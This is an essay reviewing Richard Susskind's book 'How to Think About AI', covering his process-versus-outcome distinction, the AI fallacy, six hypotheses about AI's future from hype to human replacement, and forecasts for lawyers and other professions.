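# Richard Susskind's "How to Think About AI" and its map of possible AI futures

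## The book, its author and its two ways of thinking about AI

*How to Think About AI* (2025), subtitled *A Guide for the Perplexed*, is a short book for general readers by Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology. Oxford University Press published it in Britain in March 2025, with an American release due in April, according to *Best of Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Seyfarth. Susskind offers a way to sort the debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and a map of the futures that the participants expect.

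Susskind wrote a doctorate on AI and the law at Balliol College, Oxford, in the 1980s. From 1998 to 2023 he was technology adviser to six successive Lord Chief Justices, the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Richard Susskind steps down as Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice*). The Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2025) lists eleven books by him, including *The Future of Law* (1996), *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) and *The Future of the Professions* (2015), which he wrote with his son, the economist Daniel Susskind.

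Most of Susskind's earlier books were for lawyers and other professionals. According to ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?*, the new one is for the layperson and rests on the view that technology is too important to leave to technologists. Its twelve chapters fall into five parts. "Understanding AI" gives a brief history and the hypotheses about where AI is heading. "Thinking differently" contains the distinction that the rest of the book relies on. "Making AI work" covers organisations and jobs, "Confronting the risks" covers dangers and regulation, and "Contemplating the future" covers machine consciousness, virtual worlds and the fate of humanity.

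### Chomsky and Kissinger

In February 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote with two co-authors in the *Wall Street Journal* that the chatbot ChatGPT heralded an intellectual revolution. Less than two weeks later the linguist Noam Chomsky, also with two co-authors, called ChatGPT a false promise in the *New York Times*. Chomsky objected to how it works, arguing that it finds statistical patterns in vast quantities of text, whereas a human mind works from little information and looks for explanations.

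Susskind uses Chomsky to represent process-thinkers, who judge AI by how it works inside, and Kissinger to represent outcome-thinkers, who judge it by its results. Publishers Weekly's *How to Think About AI* (2025) notes that Susskind treats this difference as crucial to understanding AI's history and direction. Lawson, in *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, describes it as a contrast between a system's architecture and its function. Susskind models the pairing on C. P. Snow's *The Two Cultures*, the 1959 lecture on scientists and literary intellectuals who could not talk to each other.

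On this reading, Chomsky and Kissinger need not contradict each other, because a statistical program can write a usable contract without understanding it. This resolves some disputes about AI, but many remain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped counts among the "AI Doubters", argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that some products sold as AI do not do what their sellers promise, which is a complaint about outcomes. Whether people focus on process or outcomes is therefore separate from how much they expect of AI, even though in Susskind's chosen pair the process thinker is the doubter and the outcome thinker is the enthusiast.

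### The AI fallacy

Susskind's preference for outcomes goes back to a mistake. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a lecture version of their book, describes the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from a human specialist. Richard Susskind helped build one with Phillip Capper, the leading authority on Britain's Latent Damage Act 1986. Capper explained how to work through a problem under the Act, and the program told non-experts whether the Act covered them and when their time to sue ran out.

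In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, without trying to reason as he did. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player explores about a hundred in a turn. If the only way to build such a system had been to write down an expert's instructions, chess at the highest level would have looked safe from computers, because Kasparov could offer a few tips but would otherwise have appealed to intuition and experience.

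The argument that had misled Susskind was that experts cannot say how they do what they do, and a machine can match them only by doing it the same way, so no machine will match them. Experts often can't explain how they work, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can match them without working the same way. The Susskinds named this mistake the AI fallacy, the belief that a machine must work as humans do to match human performance. They quote the AI researcher Patrick Winston: "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us."

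Giving up the fallacy removes one reason for thinking that machines can't do a task, but it gives no reason to think that a machine will do it, still less by a particular date. To support that prediction, one has to point to a machine that already does the task, or to a trend.

Professionals often say that judgement is the thing no machine can have. Susskind and Susskind argue that people ask a professional for judgement because they face uncertainty, so it is more useful to ask whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person. Their example is a Stanford University system that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or not, about as accurately as leading dermatologists, by drawing on 129,450 past cases, more than any doctor sees in a lifetime. This change of question works well for diagnosis, where there is a fact to get right, but less well when the client is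 unsure what to want, such as whether to settle a dispute with a brother, because no stock of past cases contains the right answer.

### A chatbot that comforts

In the fifth chapter, "We Don't Have the Words", Susskind applies the argument to vocabulary. He proposes the terms "quasi-judgement", "quasi-empathy" and "quasi-creativity" for what machines do when they produce the results that people produce through judgement, empathy and creativity. In *Richard Susskind*, a review for the Irish Mathematical Society, Lyu (2025) illustrates the idea with a chatbot that gives comforting replies to someone in distress.

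The chatbot feels nothing, so a process-thinker concludes that it has no empathy. Susskind agrees, in the ordinary sense of the word. The fallacy is to conclude that it therefore cannot comfort anyone. We can judge whether it comforts a user by whether they calm down, sleep or ring a friend. If its replies have the same effect as a kind listener's would, the machine has produced the result of empathy without having empathy, which Susskind calls "quasi-empathy".

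Susskind therefore concedes more with the prefix than he seems to. He told Marr (2025), in the interview *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*, that it was inaccurate to call a machine creative because creativity is "a distinctively human process", but that machines certainly do produce things nobody has produced before. He accepts process-thinkers' use of the word while still crediting machines with the result.

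The example has some support. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because a machine can simulate empathy without human biases, though they acknowledge serious pitfalls. But Frederik Anseel, a business school dean quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why do we trust failing humans more than we trust flawless AI?*, said that people appear to perform better with AI's help until they discover that the advice comes from an AI. If comfort works the same way, the same message will have different effects depending on who the reader thinks sent it.

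The Law Society of Ireland's *Warning* reports an event at which a solicitor put a version of this objection to Susskind, saying that clients in a crisis want human empathy and connection and do not want to talk to a robot. Susskind answered that it was a fallacy to expect AI simply to copy human capabilities, and that future clients would want outcomes and have no attachment to existing methods. This does not quite meet the objection. The solicitor's claim was that some people want to be cared about, and for them the caring is the outcome, not that a machine must feel in order to write soothing sentences. Susskind could reply that fewer people want this than lawyers suppose. He may well be right, but that is a guess about clients, and the AI fallacy is irrelevant to it.

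Critics of AI have also been inventing words, for much the same reason. Barreiro (2026), in *Quando as Máquinas “Pensam”*, proposes a non-anthropomorphic vocabulary for Portuguese, arguing that saying a model "understands" or "hallucinates" misleads people about what it can do. Susskind dislikes "hallucination" too. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna prefer to call a chatbot a "text extruding machine", which Inside Story calls a glorious takedown. That label describes the mechanism but not whether the text was useful. "Quasi-empathy" leaves out the mechanism instead, and because it contains the word "empathy", it invites the comparison with people that Susskind wants readers to give up.

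### Defining AI by what it does

Mlčáková's review, *Susskind, R.: How To Think About AI* (2025), reports that Susskind divides existing definitions of AI into those that describe how it works and those that describe what it does. His own definition is of the second kind. *Is the future bright?* (The Critic, 2025) gives it as "massively capable systems" that can ultimately outperform humans. The advantage of defining AI by what it does is that the definition still applies when the technology changes. The rule-based programs of the 1980s and today's chatbots work in almost completely different ways, so a definition based on how one works would exclude the other.

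But this definition is vague. "Massively capable" sets no threshold, so it could include a pocket calculator, which outperforms every human at long division. Bender (2026) instead treats "artificial intelligence" as the name of a research field, which leaves open whether the products sold under that name have anything in common. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, define it as the simulation of behaviour that people usually associate with human intelligence. They also argue that rival definitions reflect different philosophical presuppositions more than disagreement over evidence, which is similar to Susskind's explanation of why Chomsky and Kissinger disagree.

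The choice matters for the book's forecasts because Susskind defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its results, as AI that matches human performance across the full range of cognitive tasks. A system that did this would count as AGI even if it did not think as people do.

### Two errors about the future

Susskind names two habits that spoil forecasts, both quoted by Ethics Unwrapped. Technological myopia is the tendency to "pay excessive attention to the current version and its current limitations" when judging a technology's long-term potential. Irrational rejectionism is the dogmatic dismissal of systems that the critic has not bothered to see in action. Susskind describes hearing people criticize ChatGPT and learning, after a few questions, that they had never used it.

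Process-thinking feeds the myopia because a process-thinker's expertise is in how today's systems work. Cross warns in a *Law Gazette* review, *How to Think About AI*, that lawmakers who think this way will regulate today's technology and miss what is coming soon. Past experience gives Richard Susskind's argument a good deal of support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do*, Daniel Susskind observes that technological progress has repeatedly crossed the lines experts draw between what AI can and cannot do. Economists, for example, long held that machines could take over routine tasks but not non-routine ones, a distinction that no longer holds.

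The biases that Ethics Unwrapped takes from Susskind's book all lead people to expect too little of AI, but people can also expect too much. According to *The imaginary patient. Fantastic health data and where to find them*, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals were still training them five years later. Hinton was looking well beyond the technology of 2016, as Susskind recommends, but he was wrong about the timing and about what a radiologist's job consists of. Narayanan and Kapoor list several biases that lead people to expect too much, including the halo effect, where a buyer sees a machine win at chess or Go and assumes it will be good at something else.

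Susskind's charge of irrational rejectionism is fair against the people he describes, but it has little force against informed critics. Whether Chomsky's argument about how language models learn is sound doesn't depend on whether he has ever used one, and an afternoon with a chatbot shows little about how well it will perform in a hospital.

### Where process still matters

Even someone who cares only about results needs to know something about process, because the results they have seen come from past cases and the ones they care about are in the future. Members of the team that built the Stanford skin classifier later noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. Rulers were associated with malignant lesions in the training photographs, and the system had learned that association. Its score on similar photographs would not have revealed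 this, so someone had to ask what the system was responding to. A clinic whose staff photograph every mole beside a ruler would want to know this before buying the system.

Susskind's own forecasting depends on facts about how people make AI systems. His case to Marr for looking past today's systems rests partly on the claim that the computing power available to train AI doubles every six months. That makes twenty doublings in a decade, or roughly a millionfold increase (the figure in the interview is a billionfold). An outcome-thinker who refused to look at such facts could only wait to see what AI systems turn out to do.

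Responsibility is even harder to judge from results. After an accident, everyone may agree on what happened to the victim, but a court still has to decide how it came about and whether the maker, the operator or the person who ignored a warning was at fault. Mlčáková reports that the book's chapter on confusions treats the demand that AI explain its processes as part of the AI fallacy. That seems fair when the demand is for a human-style train of thought. But a prisoner refused parole needs an explanation because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its grounds. Susskind and Susskind themselves ask whether people would be comfortable with machines that pass life sentences or decide to turn off life support, even if the machines could do it well, a question that makes no sense if only the result counts.

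Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, an essay for the British Academy, admits three limits to the approach. Some working practices might be valuable in themselves, though Susskind struggles to think of one. A new method may not be sustainable without the people and processes it replaces. And what clients want may not be what they need. Susskind calls all three limits peripheral, but the last looks more serious, because outcome-thinking needs somebody to decide which outcome counts. The distressed person may rate the chatbot highly tonight and be lonelier in a year, so the chatbot could count as a success or a failure depending on which outcome is measured.

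Another gap concerns design. In a review quoted by Naughton (2026) in *Abbate on Susskind on AI*, the historian of computing Janet Abbate objects that Susskind never urges readers to think about how AI could be designed or deployed differently. Someone who leaves AI's inner workings to others is poorly placed to ask for a different design.

Reviewers disagree about whether the book takes sides. Lyu finds that it calls neither way of thinking right or wrong and recommends combining them. Mlčáková complains that Susskind's preference is plain throughout, on process and outcome and on much else. Mlčáková has the stronger case, because the AI fallacy is a process-thinker's mistake and no reviewer mentions a matching fallacy for outcome-thinkers. Mlčáková does not mind very much, because Susskind argues for each position in detail and always sets out the alternatives, leaving readers free to choose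 a different one.

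## Six hypotheses about where AI is heading

Susskind's map of the future, like his definition of AI, is mostly about what AI will be able to do. In chapter two, "On technology", he sets out five hypotheses: hype, GenAI+, artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and singularity. He adds a sixth, the AI evolution hypothesis, only in the last chapter, "The great schism". Mlčáková, who places the first five on pages 44 to 50, says there are six but names only five. Susskind was already counting six in a June 2025 podcast interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*. By June 2026 he was presenting them as a single list, according to *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026), the legal services company Axiom's account of a talk in London.

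### Hype and GenAI+

People who hold the hype hypothesis expect AI's limitations to prevent wide adoption, the bubble to burst and everyone to return to the old ways of working. For example, a solicitor might ask a chatbot to draft a will, find that it leaves the house to someone who has died, and go back to the firm's own templates.

The AI investment bubble could burst without people giving up AI. Investors lost fortunes in the dot-com crash of 2000, but people kept using the web. People would return to the old ways only if AI cost more than it was worth, even to those who already use it. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe one way this could happen. The data and computing that AI needs might grow so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain the better choice for most jobs. They compare such an AI to nuclear fusion, which might always be a couple of decades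 away.

Susskind rejects the hype hypothesis for two reasons. He told the American Arbitration Association that, with such "massive effort and massive investment", the market is very likely to overcome many of today's faults. In the book, he also points out that AI already brings "significant efficiency and productivity gains". The second reason is better, because heavy investment doesn't guarantee success. Governments have spent heavily on fusion for decades without getting a power station. But a firm that already saves time with AI has little reason to stop, whatever happens to share prices. A Goodreads reviewer found Susskind relatively fair to the other hypotheses but wrote that he "basically dismisses" this one.

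Some sceptics object to the language used to describe AI rather than to forecasts of what it will do. In an article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026), the writer asks what makes a system superintelligent when it may only be very fast at producing "statistically probable answers", and complains that AI's promoters exploit the vagueness of words like "intelligence". But the forecast under attack is that AI will diagnose patients correctly most of the time. If that forecast is right, hospitals will have a reason to buy the system whatever it is called.

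Under the GenAI+ hypothesis, today's kind of system becomes fully reliable and needs less and less supervision, but then improves little. A widow with one house and two children would get a sound will by answering questions on her phone, without a lawyer checking it, but a farmer who wants to leave the land to one of three children without starting a feud would still go to a solicitor.

Susskind calls this view "wildly more plausible" than hype. He expects the reliability to arrive by 2030 and thinks it alone would fundamentally change the need for both junior and senior lawyers. He does not believe in the ceiling, partly because the computing power available to train AI has grown so fast. He acknowledges that its doubling time may be lengthening from six months to ten, which would reduce a decade's growth from a millionfold to about 4,000-fold.

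For the GenAI+ hypothesis to be right, engineers would have to remove AI's errors without adding much to its abilities. That would be hard, because a more reliable program can take on longer jobs. A program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time. Perfecting today's systems would therefore also extend what they can do, though they could still be unable to do work that needs a skill they lack altogether.

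### AGI and superintelligence

AGI, as Susskind uses the term, would also handle the farmer's will. It would talk to the family, notice that one son answers every question for his father, and suggest a division that all three children could accept. People might still be slow to use it. In England and Wales, two witnesses must be present when someone signs a will, however good the program is. More generally, Susskind separates the advance of a technology from its adoption, which regulation, culture and economics can all hold back.

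This hypothesis is right only if AI matches people at every cognitive task, including work where nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like. Susskind's main evidence that this may be near is the opinion of AI developers. He told Axiom's audience that in 2022 leading developers put AGI 20 to 40 years away, and that many now say five to ten. In a lecture at Gresham College, his son Daniel Susskind (2026) likewise says the heads of the large technology companies all make roughly the same claim.

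Richard Susskind's use of these sources is awkward, because he warns in the book that technology leaders are "often too vested" to speak reliably about AI's future effects. A company raising money for AGI has a reason to say that AGI is close. And an estimate that fell by at least fifteen years in such a short time could easily move again, in either direction.

Forecasters also define AGI differently. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. Some cover only economically relevant thinking. A forecaster using one of these could announce AGI years before any system meets Susskind's test, because a system that fails at some ordinary human task does not meet it.

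Superintelligent systems would outperform humans and rapidly build more capable successors, which would do the same in turn. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. Superintelligence would make little difference to the farmer, because a good solicitor's will is already about as good as a will can be. It would matter much more in work where performance has no obvious upper limit, such as scientific research, and most of all in AI research.

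The chain reaction requires AI systems that can do all of AI research, and each generation must speed up the work by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Susskind cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic that AI wrote nearly all the code in recent versions of its model, Claude. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. If coding took half of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would go only twice as fast.

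Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that this kind of self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out. Susskind does not forecast one either. In a LinkedIn review, Paul Morrison reads him as treating the more spectacular futures as relevant possibilities, without concluding that they are likely.

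### Singularity and AI evolution

Susskind uses "singularity" to mean the merging of humans and machines, an idea he takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Others use the word more loosely. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that in ten years people will realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now". Hassabis was talking about the scale and speed of AGI's effects, which could be ten times those of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster, whether or not humans merge with machines.

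A merger would need devices that carry thoughts between brain and computer quickly and safely, and people who want them. Cleverer AI might help engineers design such devices, but it would not make anyone accept an implant. Susskind writes that virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces will "completely" close the gap between humans and the digital world. Today's implants restore a lost ability by letting some paralysed people type or speak through a computer, whereas Kurzweil wants to extend what everybody can think.

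The AI evolution hypothesis comes from cosmologists such as Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025. Susskind explained it to Marr by comparing the universe's 13.8 billion years with humanity's couple of hundred thousand. He said our only contribution to the cosmos may be to create a much greater intelligence that eventually spreads through the universe and replaces us. At the London event he called this the replacement hypothesis.

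This hypothesis combines a prediction that machines will replace us with the view that humanity's purpose is to produce them. Machines might outlast us, but that would not make producing them our purpose, any more than dinosaurs existed to make room for mammals. The prediction also requires more than superintelligence, since the machines would have to survive without us and replace us, deliberately or by accident.

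The Critic describes Susskind as unhappy with the other five hypotheses and focused on this one. That does not fit Susskind's own statement that "what if AGI?" is the book's central argument, or Axiom's report that AGI is the scenario he takes most seriously for planning. Mlčáková reports that he expects AI to surpass humans eventually, but AI could do that without replacing them.

### Planning for AGI without predicting it

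Susskind advises preparing for AGI even if it is not certain, or even likely, to arrive. "We should plan for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035," he writes. He thinks its effects, good and bad, would be so large that leaders who make no plans are guilty of a "dereliction of duty". He calls this what-if-AGI thinking. In Lyu's summary, it means imagining a world with AGI and asking what rules it would need, who would share the wealth, what jobs would be left and how to protect people's rights and dignity.

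Lyu calls the dates a warning rather than a prediction. Susskind is less consistent, because his book also calls AGI "a probable future". The argument is stronger without the word "probable", as an example with invented numbers shows.

A law firm can have good reason to prepare for AGI even if its partners think AGI is unlikely. Suppose the firm would lose £10 million if AGI arrived while it was unprepared. Preparing costs £200,000 and would prevent a fifth of the loss, or £2 million. If the chance of AGI is 30 per cent, preparing saves £600,000 on average, three times what it costs. The firm breaks even at a chance of 10 per cent, and below that it should spend the money on something else.

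If preparing would prevent only a fiftieth of the loss, it would save £200,000. Even if AGI were certain, the firm would then only break even. The argument therefore holds only if the chance of AGI is not negligible and preparing would actually help. Susskind spends most of his effort on the chance of AGI, but it is at least as hard to establish that preparing would help.

Weighing probability against stakes can also justify too much when the stakes are enormous. If a government expects AGI to cost a trillion pounds, even a tiny chance of it will seem to justify almost any spending. The same reasoning would justify spending on every other imaginable catastrophe, and no government can pay for them all. It also leaves unclear why Susskind stops at AGI, since superintelligence would matter even more. The best explanation is probably that people have some idea how to prepare for machines that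 match them, but much less for machines that far exceed them.

Martin (2025), in *The AI Law Professor*, makes the advice more concrete for law firms by suggesting that they model what happens if AGI arrives in five years instead of ten, and run small trials of charging for results instead of hours. These are good choices because they are cheap and would also be useful under GenAI+. If reliable software drafts a contract in minutes, hourly billing is under threat whether or not AGI ever arrives.

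A defence of the argument, which the Goodreads reviewer draws from Susskind, is that preparation is never wasted because scaling back is easier than scaling up. This is true of plans but less true of staffing decisions. Axiom reports that law firms are already taking on fewer graduates. A firm that stops training lawyers because it expects AGI in 2032 will be short of experienced ones in 2040 if AGI is late, and it can't go back and train them.

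### How the hypotheses fit together

Susskind doesn't assign probabilities to the six hypotheses. He told the American Arbitration Association that even the AI community is divided among them, and that nobody can "future proof" a business or a career against all of them. He does rank some of them in words, for example by calling GenAI+ more plausible than hype. But the law firm needs a probability for its calculation, and Susskind gives a range of dates instead.

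It would be hard to assign probabilities to Susskind's hypotheses, because several could be true together. Hype, GenAI+, AGI and superintelligence mark increasing levels of capability, while singularity and AI evolution describe what happens to humans. If AI surpassed us in 2040, some people linked their brains to it, and it then outlived everyone, the superintelligence, singularity and AI evolution hypotheses would all have been right. Hypotheses could also come true at different times, since a bubble that bursts in 2027 would not rule out AGI in 2040. A forecaster would do better to ask what AI will be able to do by a given year and, separately, what will happen to people.

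Another part of the book may explain the mixture. According to The Critic, Susskind takes from the scholar Walter Ong a history of human communication that runs through speech, script and print. He extends it to an age of AI, then to transhumanism, and conceivably to the replacement of humanity. The singularity and AI evolution hypotheses look like the last two stages of that history, added to the end of a scale of capability.

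The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak also decline to give probabilities, but they say explicitly that their five worlds can mix and that humanity could move from one to another. They separate how capable AI becomes from whether the result is good. "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia" have similar technology but opposite outcomes, as do "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse". Their list does not include a merger of humans and machines. When the physicist John Preskill asked where the cyborgs were, Aaronson suggested that "Cyborgia" could belong to any of three worlds, depending on whether one regards such a life as heaven, hell or neither.

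### The hypotheses in December 2026

The clearest evidence against an early plateau comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove it and failed, but improved a longstanding bound on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the conjecture "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In September, AI solved a million-dollar problem about the equations of fluid motion, the subject of Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

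*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Claude went from failure to success in little more than three months.

Anyone who expected AI to have stopped improving by now was wrong, at least about mathematics. GenAI+ is harder to test because "today's systems" keep changing. If the phrase means the systems of March 2025, when the book came out, AI has already passed the limit the hypothesis sets. If it means whatever systems are current, a believer can raise the limit after every success, and no result will count against the hypothesis.

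Reliability has improved less than peak ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. So the reliability expected under GenAI+ has not arrived, even though AI can already prove theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove. A system can evidently be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so AI does not have to reach Susskind's levels of capability in order.

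Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other work. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can practise on millions of problems and learn from its failures. Nobody can check the farmer's will that way, because the family may not find out for twenty years whether it prevented a dispute. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed whether AI's new proofs amount to AGI and why real-world tasks are hard to turn into training exercises.

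Patel has since become much more confident. In 2025, according to the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, the start of Susskind's range.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, arguing that the revolution required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On this view, very clever AI will be one part of a much larger transition.

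Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, because matching experts is not the same as automating all work. AGI in Susskind's sense could arrive in 2033, and the economy could still take until 2040 or later to reorganise around it. Wiblin's guest Toby Ord, by contrast, was referring to AGI itself when he said in July that it could easily be more than a decade away, though this was before the autumn's results in mathematics.

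The dispute over dates matters less for what-if-AGI thinking than one might expect. Erdil, who expects the longer wait, still gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is twice the break-even chance for the invented law firm, so the partners could accept Erdil's forecast and still have reason to prepare, as long as they could think of something that would help.

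## What the book predicts for lawyers, doctors and other professions

How a profession should prepare for AI depends on what its clients are paying for. Susskind thinks they pay for results, and hire professionals only because nobody has found a better way to get them. In 2017 he told two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health rather than neurosurgeons, and that in about fifty years people will probably find it remarkable that surgeons used to cut heads open. He describes the talk in his British Academy essay, and according to Lyu, the book uses the same example.

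Professionals tend to define themselves by how they work. Botsford, in *Book review*, quotes Susskind on the "long years of education, training, and plain hard graft" behind their status and often their wealth. So when they think about AI, they ask whether a machine could practise their craft. Susskind gives the example of an online court, where the parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically and a judge sends back a decision. A barrister may reasonably doubt that a robot will ever deliver a good closing speech, but this court has no closing speeches, so it doesn't matter how hard that skill is to copy.

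Susskind uses the term "not-us thinking" for professionals' tendency to see more scope for AI in other people's work than in their own. He and Daniel Susskind found it in all eight professions they studied for their 2015 book. He admitted to the American Arbitration Association that he has a touch of it himself. He wrote *How to Think About AI* without AI, partly because using it felt like cheating, and he put that down to his "irrational side".

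Eight professions can't all be less exposed than the others, so the members of most of them must be wrong about something, but they could be wrong about the other professions rather than their own. Accountants know the awkward cases in their own work but see only the routine part of a doctor's job. They may be right about accountancy and too quick to assume that machines can do medicine. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, was also judging work outside his field when he made his mistaken forecast about radiologists. Nick Abrahams, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, points out in the Law Society Gazette that the number of radiologists in the US has grown by 1.4 per cent a year since that forecast.

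### Automation, innovation and elimination

Susskind distinguishes three ways in which AI can change work. Automation means using a machine to do an existing task faster or more cheaply. Innovation, in his narrow sense, means getting the same result in a way that was not possible before. Elimination means removing the problem so that nobody needs the service. In medicine, a robot that does part of an operation is automation, a treatment that needs no cutting is innovation, and preventing the illness is elimination.

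Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay a builder the last £8,000 for a new kitchen because the worktop is cracked. Under automation, each side's solicitor uses AI to draft letters in minutes, but the dispute otherwise proceeds as it would have in 1990. Under innovation, the homeowner and builder upload the contract, photographs and messages to an online service that proposes a settlement or decides the case, and neither hires a solicitor. Under elimination, the dispute never arises, because software linked to the contract requests a photograph when the worktop arrives, detects the crack and orders a replacement before anyone fits it. Susskind compares this to putting a fence at the top of a cliff instead of an ambulance at the bottom.

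He wants organisations to build legal rules into their software in the same way. Axiom reports that at the London event in June 2026 he compared this to solitaire on a phone, where the software blocks you from putting a red four on a red five. But solitaire has few rules and no hard cases. If someone programs an employment rule wrongly, the software will apply the mistake to every employee, and they will need somewhere to complain.

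AI also makes disputes cheaper to start. Abrahams mentions Garfield AI, an AI-powered law firm that charges £2 to send a letter demanding payment. A builder who would once have written off a small debt may now pursue it. The courts will have fewer cases only if AI prevents more disputes than it provokes.

The book's example of elimination is the horse manure that filled the streets of the world's cities in the 1890s. The car got rid of it, not a better machine for clearing it up. Susskind warns professionals that "the competition that kills you won't look like you". Whether a change counts as innovation or elimination can depend on whose job is at stake. The car gave passengers a new way to travel, but it eliminated the work of clearing manure. Cars also brought crashes, insurance and speed limits, which created a good deal of work for lawyers.

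An organisation can keep running while it automates because it can change one step at a time. The builder's solicitor can start drafting letters with AI without changing the fees, the staff or the courts. But an online service that settles the dispute doesn't use solicitors' letters, so improving the letters won't produce such a service. Susskind therefore wants people to design these systems from the ground up.

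The interviewer on Axiom's podcast recalled the book's comparison with changing the wheels on a car while it is going round the track. Susskind replied that an organisation should have one group working on efficiency and another working in parallel on what the organisation should become in the 2030s. He says little about why a successful firm would pay for the second group, which in a firm that charges by the hour would be building something that removes the hours it sells.

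### The forecast and its record

In June 2025 Susskind told the American Arbitration Association that over the next two or three years law firms would use AI mainly to become more productive and profitable. In the 2030s, he expects people to use AI for work they would once have taken to an expert, which will make "the AI-empowered client" a law firm's biggest competitor. He expects the same in accountancy and architecture. In 2026 he still expected the first stage to last another two to three years, so it would end a year later than he had first predicted, but still before 2030.

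Susskind gave a timeline for the second stage in an article for *The Times*, which LexisNexis' *Legal AI won't replace you. Poor judgement will* (2025) dates to 27 March 2025. He forecast "little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035", provided that the leaders of most AI companies are "right about the speed of technological advance". The forecast therefore depends on people who, according to the book, often have too much at stake to be reliable.

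Abrahams replied that Susskind had suggested in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008) that machines would take over from lawyers, and that nearly 17 years later there were more lawyers than ever. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Population of solicitors in England and Wales* puts the number now practising at 176,440, and its *Breakdown of routes to admission* shows that the number of people qualifying has increased. But admissions lag behind hiring, because solicitors usually need two years of work experience before they qualify. Susskind says firms are already cutting their graduate intake, but Axiom's account of his talk gives no figures. If he is right, admissions should start to fall in about 2028.

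Abrahams expects demand for lawyers to keep growing because of the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. If AI cuts a lawyer's time on a contract from ten hours to two, lawyers will need five times as many contracts to stay as busy. Many people and small businesses can't afford a lawyer now, so demand could grow enough to protect lawyers from automation. But if the client's own software handles the whole contract, as Susskind expects in the 2030s, the lawyer spends no time on it, and no increase in demand can make up for that.

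The dispute is therefore about whether clients will still want a lawyer involved. Abrahams has some evidence that they will. Lawpath, the online legal service Abrahams co-founded, found little interest in a version with no human help and succeeded by combining software with lawyers. But Abrahams has a commercial interest in that combination, and the software Lawpath's customers turned down was much weaker than what Susskind has in mind. The legal academic John Flood, in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, makes the more basic objection that trusted advisers do not exactly deliver outcomes, but offer views and ideas the client would not have thought of. The homeowner, for example, might go to a solicitor wanting the £8,000 and decide after their conversation that a new worktop and an apology would be enough.

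Susskind has also set earlier deadlines. In 2016 he told a Law Society conference that the profession had about five years to reinvent itself, and that in the 2020s lawyers would no longer be face-to-face advisers, as the Law Society Gazette reported. A year later he called the 2020s the decade of disruption, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The robots are taking over, and the legal profession is not immune* (2017). In Legal Cheek's *AI and online courts will flourish and replace 'old ways of working'* (2019), he said that AI and online courts would come to life in that decade. Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ's tech adviser as he predicts AI future* reports him saying that the legal world could be "turned on its head" by 2030. He now places the transformation in the 2030s, about a decade later than he predicted about nine years ago.

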